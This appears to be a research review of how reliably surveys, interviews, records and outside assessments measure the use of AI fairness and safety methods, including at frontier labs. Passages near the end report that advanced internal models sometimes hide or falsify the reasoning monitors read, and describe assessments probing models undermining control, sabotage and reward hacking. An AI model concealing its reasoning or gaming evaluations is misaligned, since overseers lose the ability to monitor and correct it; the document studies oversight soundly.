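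Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less likely to consider it ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model's readiness highly.

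All 11 participants could truthfully have reported in a later survey that they had used an interpretability tool, and most would have said they understood it. The researchers could detect the misuse only because they knew which problems were in the data. Researchers found mistakes in the 2022 fairness toolkit sessions in much the same way. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which people misused or over-trusted interpretability tools, so the result doesn't rest on one group of 11. Practitioners might do better at work with data they know, but nobody there would be planting errors to test whether they notice them.

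### What logs and documents leave out

Trace evidence, meaning what work leaves behind, avoids the problems of memory and flattering answers, but it has gaps of its own.

| Trace | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Someone ran a tool at a certain time | Work in other programs, and whether anyone acted on the result |
| Public code | A project includes a fairness library or a test | Private code, in-house tools, and whether anyone runs the test |
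| Published documents | What a developer chose to disclose | Internal reports, and results the company preferred not to publish |
| Incident reports | A failure became public | Unnoticed failures, and harms that testing prevented |

Public evidence probably understates how much testing companies do. A search of public code for well-known toolkits would miss the tests that most of the practitioners interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had built themselves. A bank might also keep a 50-page report on a model's limitations that only its staff and regulator can read. If it published the model with the limitations section of its card left empty, a study of model cards would record no documentation.

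Records such as software installs and published test results can also overstate how much practitioners use safety and fairness methods. A programmer may install a fairness library because another program requires it, and never use it. Companies can publish the tests their models passed and leave out the ones they failed.

Internal records would fill many of these gaps, but a company has to agree to share them. Companies that expect the records to look good are more likely to agree, which is the same selection problem that affects interviews. De Souza Santos and colleagues compared interviews with internal documents, but only those that participants supplied. Logs also need interpretation. If a log contains one fairness test and no second run, the team may have ignored a bad result, or the model may have passed the first time, and someone would have to ask the team which happened.

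### Which statements deserve the most trust

The most believable statements describe a specific, recent event that the speaker took part in and would gain nothing by inventing. "We released our last model without comparing its error rates for men and women" is a good example, because most people would be inclined to say the opposite to look good. It could still be wrong if a colleague made the comparison without telling the speaker. Statements that a policy or red team exists are also fairly reliable, since employees can easily find out whether it does and would risk being caught if they made it up. But they are weak evidence of how often anyone follows the policy or listens to the red team.

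Practitioners are also reliable when they report obstacles they have met themselves, such as a missing dataset or a manager's refusal. The model cards are modest evidence of this, since one of the sections that users found hard to write was often empty. The fairness studies suggested that practitioners are less reliable about which obstacle matters most.

Estimates of how often a team uses a method deserve more caution. In the study by Beller and colleagues, developers overestimated their testing time nearly twofold, which suggests that developers overstate activities they think they ought to do. Fairness testing is probably one of those activities, but this is an inference from ordinary software testing, so it would be a mistake to halve every reported figure.

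Practitioners' statements are least reliable when they are about how much a method helped, how well the speaker understands it, or what the speaker would do in future. The evidence on understanding comes directly from data scientists using AI tools. The evidence on how much a method helped comes from METR's measurements of coding speed, and the evidence on future conduct comes from studies of hotels and employers, so applying either to AI safety methods is again an inference. Second-hand statements about other teams also belong in this group, though that judgement is based on reasoning about what people are in a position to know, not on a measured comparison.

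Researchers could replace some of these inferences with measurements by inspecting the release records of 50 randomly chosen teams from a survey. They could then estimate how often users of a method say that they use it (*s*) and how often non-users say so (*f*). The earlier formula gives the true share of users as *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), where *r* is the reported share. With a reported share of 27 per cent and the invented rates of 90 per cent for *s* and 20 per cent for *f*, the true share is 0.07 / 0.7, or 10 per cent. The estimate would be rough with only 50 teams, and too favourable if teams with poor records refused to show them.

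## Whether the use of these methods has grown since 2019

In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues conclude that companies began using responsible AI methods more around 2023. In studies published up to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and those who looked for bias improvised. Some found it "by happenstance" or brought it up in "water cooler conversations". In studies published since 2023, the reviewers found set procedures for fairness testing, jobs such as responsible AI engineer and AI ethics specialist, company policies with compulsory checklists, and teams that audited their products with fairness toolkits.

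The evidence comes from a survey that repeated questions from 2019, interviews with the same people three years apart, and a comparison of papers from different years.

### A repeat survey with 21 respondents

Oldfield (2023), in *Technical challenges and perception*, asked a new group of practitioners the questions from the 2019 fairness survey by Holstein and colleagues. She advertised the survey to more than 2,000 people and received 21 responses.

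| | Holstein and colleagues | Oldfield |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 267 | 21 |
| Gave fairness high priority | 21% | 45% |
| Gave fairness no priority | 36% | 10% |
| Had fairness metrics | 23% of those asked | 30% |

The rise in priority is probably not due to chance alone. The percentages suggest that 20 people answered the question and nine of them gave fairness high priority, which gives a 95 per cent Wilson interval of about 26 to 66 per cent. The interval for the 2019 figure is about 17 to 26 per cent, if all 267 people answered.

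But differences in who replied could account for the whole rise. If people on teams that prioritised fairness were about three times as likely as others to answer Oldfield's survey, and no more likely than others to answer the 2019 one, 21 per cent would become 45 per cent without any team changing its priorities. That is plausible when roughly one person in 100 responds. The respondents also worked at different kinds of companies. Half of Oldfield's worked at companies with fewer than 250 employees, whereas the 2019 survey reached many people at very large companies. More of Oldfield's respondents worked in health care and finance.

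Practitioners can also give fairness priority without testing for it. The 30 per cent with fairness metrics can be at most six people, and even if 20 people answered that question, the confidence interval would run from about 15 to 52 per cent. Oldfield treats the two figures for metrics as the same. More of her respondents had control over data collection, but a smaller share of them considered fairness at that stage.

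The survey is also too old to be evidence of a change that began in 2023. Deng and colleagues cite it as a 2024 study, but Oldfield ran it in about 2021 and submitted the paper in September 2022.

Oldfield also reads her results differently from the reviewers, who quote her phrase about "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritise fairness". She wrote that the figures "could indicate" such a move, but she concluded that "very little has changed in the macro-view". In October 2023 she published an article whose title takes the opposite view to theirs, *The gap between AI practitioners and ethics is widening* (Oldfield, 2023). In it she described practitioners as overwhelmed by the number of sources of regulation and guidance.

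### The same developers in 2020 and 2023

*Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, 26 people took part in both rounds. Interviewing the same people twice is an advantage because a change in their answers can't come from recruiting a different kind of person.

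The reviewers report that these developers saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whether or not they had much experience of responsible AI work. This is useful evidence about attitudes, but it has limits. If each interview was with a different person, 29 of the 55 people interviewed in 2020 did not return for the second round. University of Sydney's *Experiencing and addressing moral ambivalence when developing digital technology* (2024), an announcement of a talk by Vaast, mentions quitting as one way developers dealt with their doubts. Some of the 29 may therefore have quit because their employers took ethics too lightly. Those who returned were three years further into their careers, and their second interviews took place soon after ChatGPT made AI ethics daily news.

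The study is about moral ambivalence, not safety methods. Developers feel this ambivalence when there are reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. They responded by quitting, educating users and other developers, and voicing concerns, none of which requires running a fairness test.

Deng and colleagues cite four other interview studies in which practitioners said they had become more aware of fairness or transparency since they started working on AI. Most people learn more about their field over several years of working in it, so practitioners would say this even if developers hired in 2024 knew no more than those hired in 2019.

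### Comparing papers from different years

Most of the evidence for growth comes from comparing older papers with newer ones. Of the 161 papers in the review, 107 date from 2023 or later. Deng and colleagues cite seven of them for the claim that many practitioners now have established procedures for fairness testing, and five for the claim that practitioners now actively use toolkits. They don't report how many of the other recent papers looked for such procedures and found none, though such findings exist. In 2024, de Souza Santos and colleagues found teams at a South American company still improvising, and in 2025 only three of the 26 people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed used explicit fairness metrics.

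Some of the recent papers are about people who could be expected to use these methods. One of the seven on fairness testing, by Smith and colleagues (2025), describes practitioners who specialise in AI fairness. Two of the five on toolkits are studies of auditing, and auditors' use of audit tools is weak evidence of what ordinary engineers do.

But the older samples were also unusual. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had been in the news for bias, and warned that their interviewees might be unusually motivated. In 2019 and 2020, Rakova and colleagues interviewed only people who worked on responsible AI. Even so, both studies found that much of the work depended on individual initiative. If specialists now have set procedures, practice has probably changed, at least among specialists.

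Geography may explain some of the difference. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in continental Europe are consistently more aware of responsible AI, often because of European Union regulation. Of the 17 papers they cite for this, 16 appeared in 2023 or later, compared with two-thirds of all papers in the review. If researchers have been interviewing more Europeans, average awareness among participants would rise even if nobody in any country had become more aware. The review doesn't break down participants by both country and year, so the size of this effect is unknown.

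Researchers also asked different questions in different years. Many early studies introduced participants to a tool to improve it, which helps explain why few had used it before. In their 2022 toolkit study, Deng and colleagues describe two such projects from 2021. One identified gaps between toolkits and practitioners' needs, and the other used a simulated scenario to develop criteria for judging toolkits. Neither had practitioners use a toolkit on a real machine learning task.

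The comparison of checklists has a similar flaw. The 2026 review contrasts a 2024 study, in which practitioners adapted a fairness checklist to their work, with a 2020 study in which such checklists were rarely part of daily practice. But the 2020 study was done to design a checklist with practitioners, so it came too early to show whether companies would adopt that checklist.

### Why the same practice might get a different answer

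Even surveys with well-matched samples could show growth that had not happened, because more practitioners now use the terms for these methods. A developer who compared a speech recogniser's errors across accents might have called this quality control in 2019 and fairness testing in 2025, and would then appear in the later results as a new user.

Regulation gives people another reason to answer differently. In 2019 it was embarrassing to say "we don't test for bias", but where a law now requires such tests, people who say so may be admitting that their company is breaking the law. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of teams used a method but 27 per cent said they did, because a fifth of the non-users falsely said yes. If a new law had raised the share of non-users who falsely said yes from 5 per cent to a fifth, the reported figure would have doubled from 13.5 to 27 per cent without any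 more testing.

About 68 per cent of Oldfield's respondents said they prioritised fairness to avoid breaking legal requirements, and 58 per cent to avoid a public relations disaster. She concludes that such motives predominate, although 95 per cent said they wanted to improve their products. Regulation can lead companies to do more testing, which would be real growth, or to make more false claims of testing, and the two would look the same in a survey.

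Researchers have an incentive to report change, because a 2025 paper about a team's new procedure is more novel than one showing that teams still improvise, which was already found in 2019. Deng and colleagues urge researchers to stop "restating known challenges". This is sensible advice, but it makes the published record a less reliable measure of how common those challenges still are. They also discuss the "positive trends" and the persistent problems in separate parts of their review, and never count how many recent papers support each side.

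The reviewers cite a 2024 survey by Jacques Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives as evidence that companies now have responsible AI policies, and later as evidence that companies struggle to put the guidelines into practice. Both can be true, but only the first counts as growth, and only in policies. The reviewers warn that companies may already be adopting such procedures without changing what they build.

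### Closed teams and new products

While these papers were appearing, some large companies cut the staff who did this work. Twitter laid off most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023, though it kept the office that sets its responsible AI policy. Later that year, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI work.

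Testing may continue after a company closes its responsible AI team, because engineers can still use the team's procedures, but the company loses the people who explained the results and persuaded others to act on them. Deng and colleagues describe new specialist roles, but also report that many studies found responsible AI teams badly understaffed and some of the jobs insecure. They list the kinds of job but not how many were created or lost, so more companies may have such a role while fewer people do the work.

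The move to generative AI could also reduce the share of products that companies test, even if they use toolkits more. Suppose a company had 20 classification models in 2019 and ran a fairness toolkit on four of them. It now runs the toolkit on 12 of the 20, but has also released 60 chatbots and writing tools, for which the toolkit has no suitable metric. The company tests three times as many products as it did in 2019, but the share it tests has fallen from 20 to 15 per cent.

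The reviewers found that standard fairness libraries mostly lack ways to evaluate whole conversations, and that practitioners struggle to say what a fair output from a generative model would be. Designers and policy staff told researchers that generative models were harder to understand than earlier systems. Responsibility is also more divided, because the company that trained the model may never see how customers use it, and the company serving those customers may know little about how the model was made.

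Companies have adopted methods for generative products that a count of toolkits would miss. Deng and colleagues cite studies since 2023 in which companies involved users in red teaming. Ren and colleagues interviewed red teamers in China, more than half of whom had been doing the work for less than a year. This may be because the occupation is growing, but high staff turnover could also explain it.

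### How much of the growth is likely to be real

Awareness has probably grown, since the repeat survey, the repeated interviews and the newer papers all indicate that it has, and each has different weaknesses. Reports that policies and specialist jobs have become more common are probably right too, because employees can easily tell whether their company has them.

Regular use of some methods must have grown since 2019, if only because they didn't exist then. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its risk management framework for AI in 2023, and the review cites two studies in which practitioners had begun to work with such frameworks. We can't tell from the evidence how much use has grown or whether it has spread beyond specialists. The figures for fairness metrics (23 per cent in 2019, 30 per cent in about 2021 and 12 per cent in 2025) come from samples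 and questions too different to establish a trend.

There is little sign that practitioners now use the methods better. The review cites studies from 2021, 2022 and 2025 in which practitioners did not understand the differences between common fairness metrics, such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. If more people now run toolkits with the same poor understanding, more teams may be releasing products based on test results they have misread.

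### How to measure the change

A new survey would need a random sample of product teams, the same questions in every round about each team's most recent release, and far more than 21 answers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, researchers would need about 290 teams in each round. They should report classification models and generative products separately, and record which teams have closed since the previous round.

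Such a survey could only measure change from now on. To find out what has happened since 2019, researchers would have to look at companies' records. They could take random samples of releases from 2019, 2022 and 2025 at the same companies and count how often somebody compared results for different groups before launch. The count would not depend on anyone's memory or on what people called the comparison.

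Counting test reports would still tend to exaggerate growth, because some early tests will have left no report. Deng and colleagues found that teams seldom documented this kind of work before 2022. Searching the saved code for comparisons between groups would find some of the missing tests.

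## What staff of frontier labs have told researchers

Few surveys or interviews have included staff of frontier labs, and those have mostly covered how capable AI models are, how fast they are improving and what companies ought to do. Staff have said much less about which safety methods their own teams use. Even so, companies sometimes treat staff opinion as safety evidence, as Anthropic did when it asked 16 employees how close one of its models was to replacing a junior colleague.

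### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company had tested how well the model works on its own, but Opus 4.6 scored so highly on most of the tests that they no longer showed its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey, which METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes in detail.

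The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). Eleven of the 16 employees chose the lowest answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged the other five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

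One of the five never said so directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some of them only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it also wrote an updated review without this objection.

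Even 16 clear answers would have given little reassurance, because the lowest option covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. Because the question looked only three months ahead, Anthropic could also compare percentage forecasts with what happened and learn, over several models, how far to trust its staff's judgement. "Under 50 per cent" is too vague for that, since someone who gave this answer for ten models could be well calibrated whether none or four of them crossed the threshold.

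The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", referred to AI Safety Level 4, the next step up on Anthropic's scale of risk, and employees read at the start that their answers were a main input for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Employees could also guess that a high answer would create more work, since Anthropic had said it would need more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident about the model's limits.

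The follow-up messages could bias the result even if nobody felt pressured. Suppose three employees misread the question and answered too high, while three others misread it and answered too low. If the company contacts only the people with high answers, it will correct the first three mistakes and leave the other three. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone.

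METR considered the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample minor problems, and the coarse answer options a significant one. It also doubted that employees could judge such matters accurately, partly because developers in its own trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Judging what a new model might do with better tools is even harder for people who have spent little time with it.

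METR also questioned whether replacing a researcher was the right threshold. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose what to study, research could speed up enormously. All 16 employees could then correctly say that the model couldn't replace a colleague, even though the danger that worried Anthropic had already arrived.

The same employees' other answers support this objection. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, they reported productivity gains of 30 to 700 per cent, with an average of 152 per cent. Without the single answer of 700 per cent, the average would be about 115 per cent, which still means that output more than doubled. These figures may well be inflated. In a discussion under *wunan's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, posters doubted similar figures from Anthropic's heaviest users of AI for the same reason that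 METR gives. But if a company dismisses its staff's reports that a model has doubled their output, it can't easily rely on their judgment that the model can't replace them.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if the risk report had been its only evidence.

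A survey like this gives stronger evidence of a possible problem than of safety. The wording discouraged high answers, so the five high answers were a good reason to examine the model further, even if some came from a misunderstanding. For the same reason, the eleven low answers were weak evidence that the model was safe. METR also advised Anthropic to survey more people, use neutral wording and state how long each person had used the model. It is unclear whether Anthropic made these changes. By August 2026, its risk report covered a different question, how much AI was already speeding up the company's research.

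### Interviews about AI that does AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers at several labs similar questions. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier labs and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits, a startup and large technology companies.

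The interviews covered forecasts and opinions about how AI might speed up AI research, whether companies would release models that could do so, the risks, and how governments should respond. None of the main questions was about which safety methods the interviewee's team used. The closest was whether colleagues regularly discussed automated research and whether they were worried. All seven lab researchers reported regular discussions, and one said the company's leaders encouraged them. Several academics said their colleagues hardly considered the subject, or saw it as a risk to their reputations.

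That contrast probably reflects a real difference in culture, but the way participants were recruited exaggerated it to an unknown degree. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten through contacts and recommendations. They asked interviewees to suggest people who would disagree with them, but only about 14 per cent of those invited took part, and lab researchers who never think about automated research had little reason to spend an hour discussing it.

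Another difficulty is that the first author developed the themes alone. For the charts that compare groups, Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's model, to classify each participant's position from the transcript. Their published example prompt includes the type of organisation the participant worked for. If Claude associates lab researchers with expecting rapid progress, it could classify ambiguous passages that way and so produce some of the difference between groups in the charts. Field and colleagues could have tested for this by removing the affiliation from the prompt and having a person who did not know it classify some of the transcripts.

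The counts don't all agree either. The abstract says that 17 of the 25 participants expected advanced research models to be kept increasingly for internal use. The results section says that half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected this, which makes ten. Adding the six who gave mixed predictions brings the total to only 16.

The reasons people gave are more useful than the counts. Participants thought companies might withhold such models to keep an advantage over competitors (12 interviews) or to use scarce computing power for their own research (ten interviews). But participants in ten interviews mentioned the need for revenue and investment, which would push companies to release the models. Participants also disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A former lab researcher called them "the dumbest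 possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Others objected that a limit precise enough to enforce might no longer match the danger.

Lab researchers see unreleased models, so they may be right to expect faster progress. Participants offered this explanation but also pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a lab, and that labs have investors to impress. Interviews can't distinguish between these explanations. Measurements inside a company can help, and METR's later assessment of Anthropic supports the view that AI is speeding up AI research, though it doesn't settle how large the speedup will become.

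### What labs should do and what they say they do

For a 2023 survey on safety methods, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sent 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society 50 statements about what developers of the most advanced AI should do, and 51 replied. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that labs should, among other things, assess risks before release, red-team their models and let third parties audit them. On average, lab staff agreed with the statements somewhat more than the other experts did.

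This shows that people inside labs accepted these methods in principle, but not that their employers used them. A respondent can support third-party audits without having to decide whether a launch should wait for one. Gao and colleagues found a similar gap between importance ratings and practice among downstream developers.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, questions the companies instead of their staff. Its AI Safety Index grades companies on safety, and the Summer 2026 edition used a questionnaire that companies answer officially. Unlike an employee, a company can consult every team before replying, and a false statement under its own name could embarrass it later. But the company knows that its answers may affect its grade, and it can choose wording that is true but flattering. For example, a lab might state that outside experts test its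 models before release without adding that they had three days.

An official answer, like an employee's, is better evidence of a lab's policy than of its practice, and it counts as one answer however many employees helped write it. Researchers would learn most by asking for facts that outsiders can check, such as how many days testers had with the last model and whether they could publish their results without approval.

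### An anonymous survey about raising concerns

In 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, opened a survey to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers the concerns people might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for reporting them. The core survey takes about five minutes and an optional extension about ten. Participants can also book an interview. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and its ethics board approved it.

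The survey covers the reporting of problems, which is closer to daily practice than most of what lab staff have told researchers. A test that finds a fault is of little use if nobody dares to report the result. But the survey won't show how often teams run fairness tests or red-team exercises.

AIWI has to establish that respondents work at a lab without learning who they are. It plans to recruit through channels that give some assurance of where people work, ask about details only insiders would know, and remove contradictory answers. These checks should keep out most casual impostors, though a former employee could pass them and a new recruit might fail. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, yet says elsewhere that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect false answers. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but an employee who fears exposure could reasonably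 hesitate to respond.

Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. Letting people skip that question protects them, but if most do, AIWI won't know whether 100 answers describe six companies or one. AIWI says it will not rank companies, so respondents have one less reason to make their employer look better or worse than it is. The answers could still be skewed in either direction, because an invitation from a whistleblowers' organisation will appeal to people with something to report, while the most frightened may stay away. AIWI has promised a report, but its description of the survey gives no results. To judge the results when they appear, readers will need details such as how many people answered and how AIWI reached them. Such details are missing from the survey in which 82 per cent of respondents said they had kept quiet about a concern.

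### What employees tell journalists

Journalists can publish what an employee says within days, and can protect people who would never fill in a survey. Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen unnamed sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, and others wanted companies to stop training new models.

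The phrase "many employees" doesn't show what share of the staff held this view. If two companies had 5,000 employees between them and only 2 per cent held it, that would be 100 people, and a good reporter could find two dozen of them. Mills describes her sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of what she reports came from people outside the companies. Readers can't tell how many of her sources had worked directly with the models.

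The article is more informative about how one safety method might be failing. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people watching. An evaluator with access to those models could test this claim without asking how many employees believe it.

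Named sources support some of the testimony. Mills quotes Anthropic's head of alignment, who wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson, as Mills reports their replies, disputed that the debate is taking place.

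A year before Mills's account, the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep powerful models to themselves mainly for commercial reasons. Only six interviews mentioned security or the fear that others would misuse or copy the technology. Mills's sources, by contrast, say companies are considering this because they can't make the models safe enough to release.

### METR's growing access to Anthropic

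Outside evaluators can compare what staff say with a company's own records, which surveys and newspaper interviews don't allow. METR talked to key employees for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to models and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

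In October 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement that gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could no longer veto what they published, but it could still require narrow redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Company's control over publication | What the company removed |
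|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February report | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, other internal documents | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Assessment of four companies | Models and non-public information | No right to approve the report | Nothing important, with exceptions that METR notes |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Internal version of the report | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
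| November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted the most when METR had the deepest access. A reviewer who has seen little confidential information has little to reveal, so an absence of redactions is a poor sign of openness unless readers also know how much the reviewer saw.

The November assessment was much larger than a staff survey. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. These people held about 15 interviews with staff and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

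METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the published evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but called this a guess.

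These findings concern capabilities, so they are weak evidence of how well Anthropic tests its models for safety. They also cover only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted this restriction when it summarised them as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Progress on work that is hard to specify or score may have been slower.

Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That is possible,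 but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which is a better reason to take the result seriously.

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that number but less informative than "about two" would have been.

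The wording mattered because Anthropic used the pace of progress as an early warning of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An official questionnaire would probably not have revealed this, because the company could have answered correctly by repeating its public sentence.

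### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors,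 the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also has a procedure for giving assessors a formal statement about what they have learned informally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

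If a lab approves interviewees in advance, staff with criticisms may stay away, as they may when a study requires their employer's permission. Formal statements can correct misunderstandings, but they also replace what an employee said with what the company is willing to confirm. Access to Slack would help, because messages written before a launch show what people worried about at the time.

Even with these limits, two of the projects could produce direct evidence about safety methods, which the surveys of lab staff lack. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine attempts to control them, whether OpenAI's evaluations can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when the company uses the models internally, and whether monitors could detect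 the reasoning behind it. Examining the last question would test, at one company, what Mills's sources said about hidden reasoning. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Transluce has a narrower task. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve). The review, still under way in early December, should show whether the tests measure what OpenAI needs. To learn whether teams act on a bad result when a launch is close, Transluce would also have to see release decisions and talk to the people who made them.

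## Which findings carry over to frontier labs

Outside assessors have only begun to examine how frontier labs test their models, so most of the evidence on why safety methods go unused comes from other companies. Most of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed concern predictive or traditional machine learning. The reviewers say it is unclear whether the findings about documentation, accountability, expertise and organisational dynamics apply to companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. They suggest that fast work and high stakes may cause problems at frontier labs that established technology companies don't have.

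### What it takes for a finding to carry over

Percentages from the older studies don't carry over, because they depend on which companies the participants worked for. An explanation can carry over if the conditions behind it also exist at a frontier lab. For example, Mink and colleagues found that freelancers left models undefended partly because they had never heard about the attacks from a course or client. That can't explain why a company with a team that studies such attacks would leave its models undefended.

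A company that doesn't face one barrier to using a method may still not use it. Suppose 60 per cent of teams at ordinary companies know how to run a safety test and half of those have time for it, so 30 per cent run it. At a frontier lab, every team might know how to run the test but only 30 per cent might have time. The same share of teams would run the test, but a training course could raise that share only at the ordinary companies.

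The table applies this reasoning to six barriers from the older studies.

| Barrier | Condition that produces it | Is it present at frontier labs? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Nobody working on the model has learned the method | Mostly no, but for some risks nobody has a good method |
| Tools that do not fit | Teams depend on tools made for other products | Partly, because models outgrow the labs' own tests |
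| No access to model or data | Another organisation holds them | No for the model, often yes for data about its use |
| Launch pressure | Missing a date seems worse than skipping a check | Yes |
| Weak authority | People who find a fault can't delay the release | Probably, to different degrees |
| Fear of speaking up | People expect to suffer for objecting | Yes, for at least some staff |

### Knowledge, tools and access

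More than 120 papers in the review found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise for it. Frontier labs, by contrast, employ many of the people who invent methods for testing large models. Anthropic's published system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, covers sabotage, reward hacking and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise a test). Few engineers at an ordinary company would know how to investigate these. But a lab's experts don't work on every team, and a specialist in sabotage may know no more about fairness metrics than the practitioners who struggled with toolkits in 2022.

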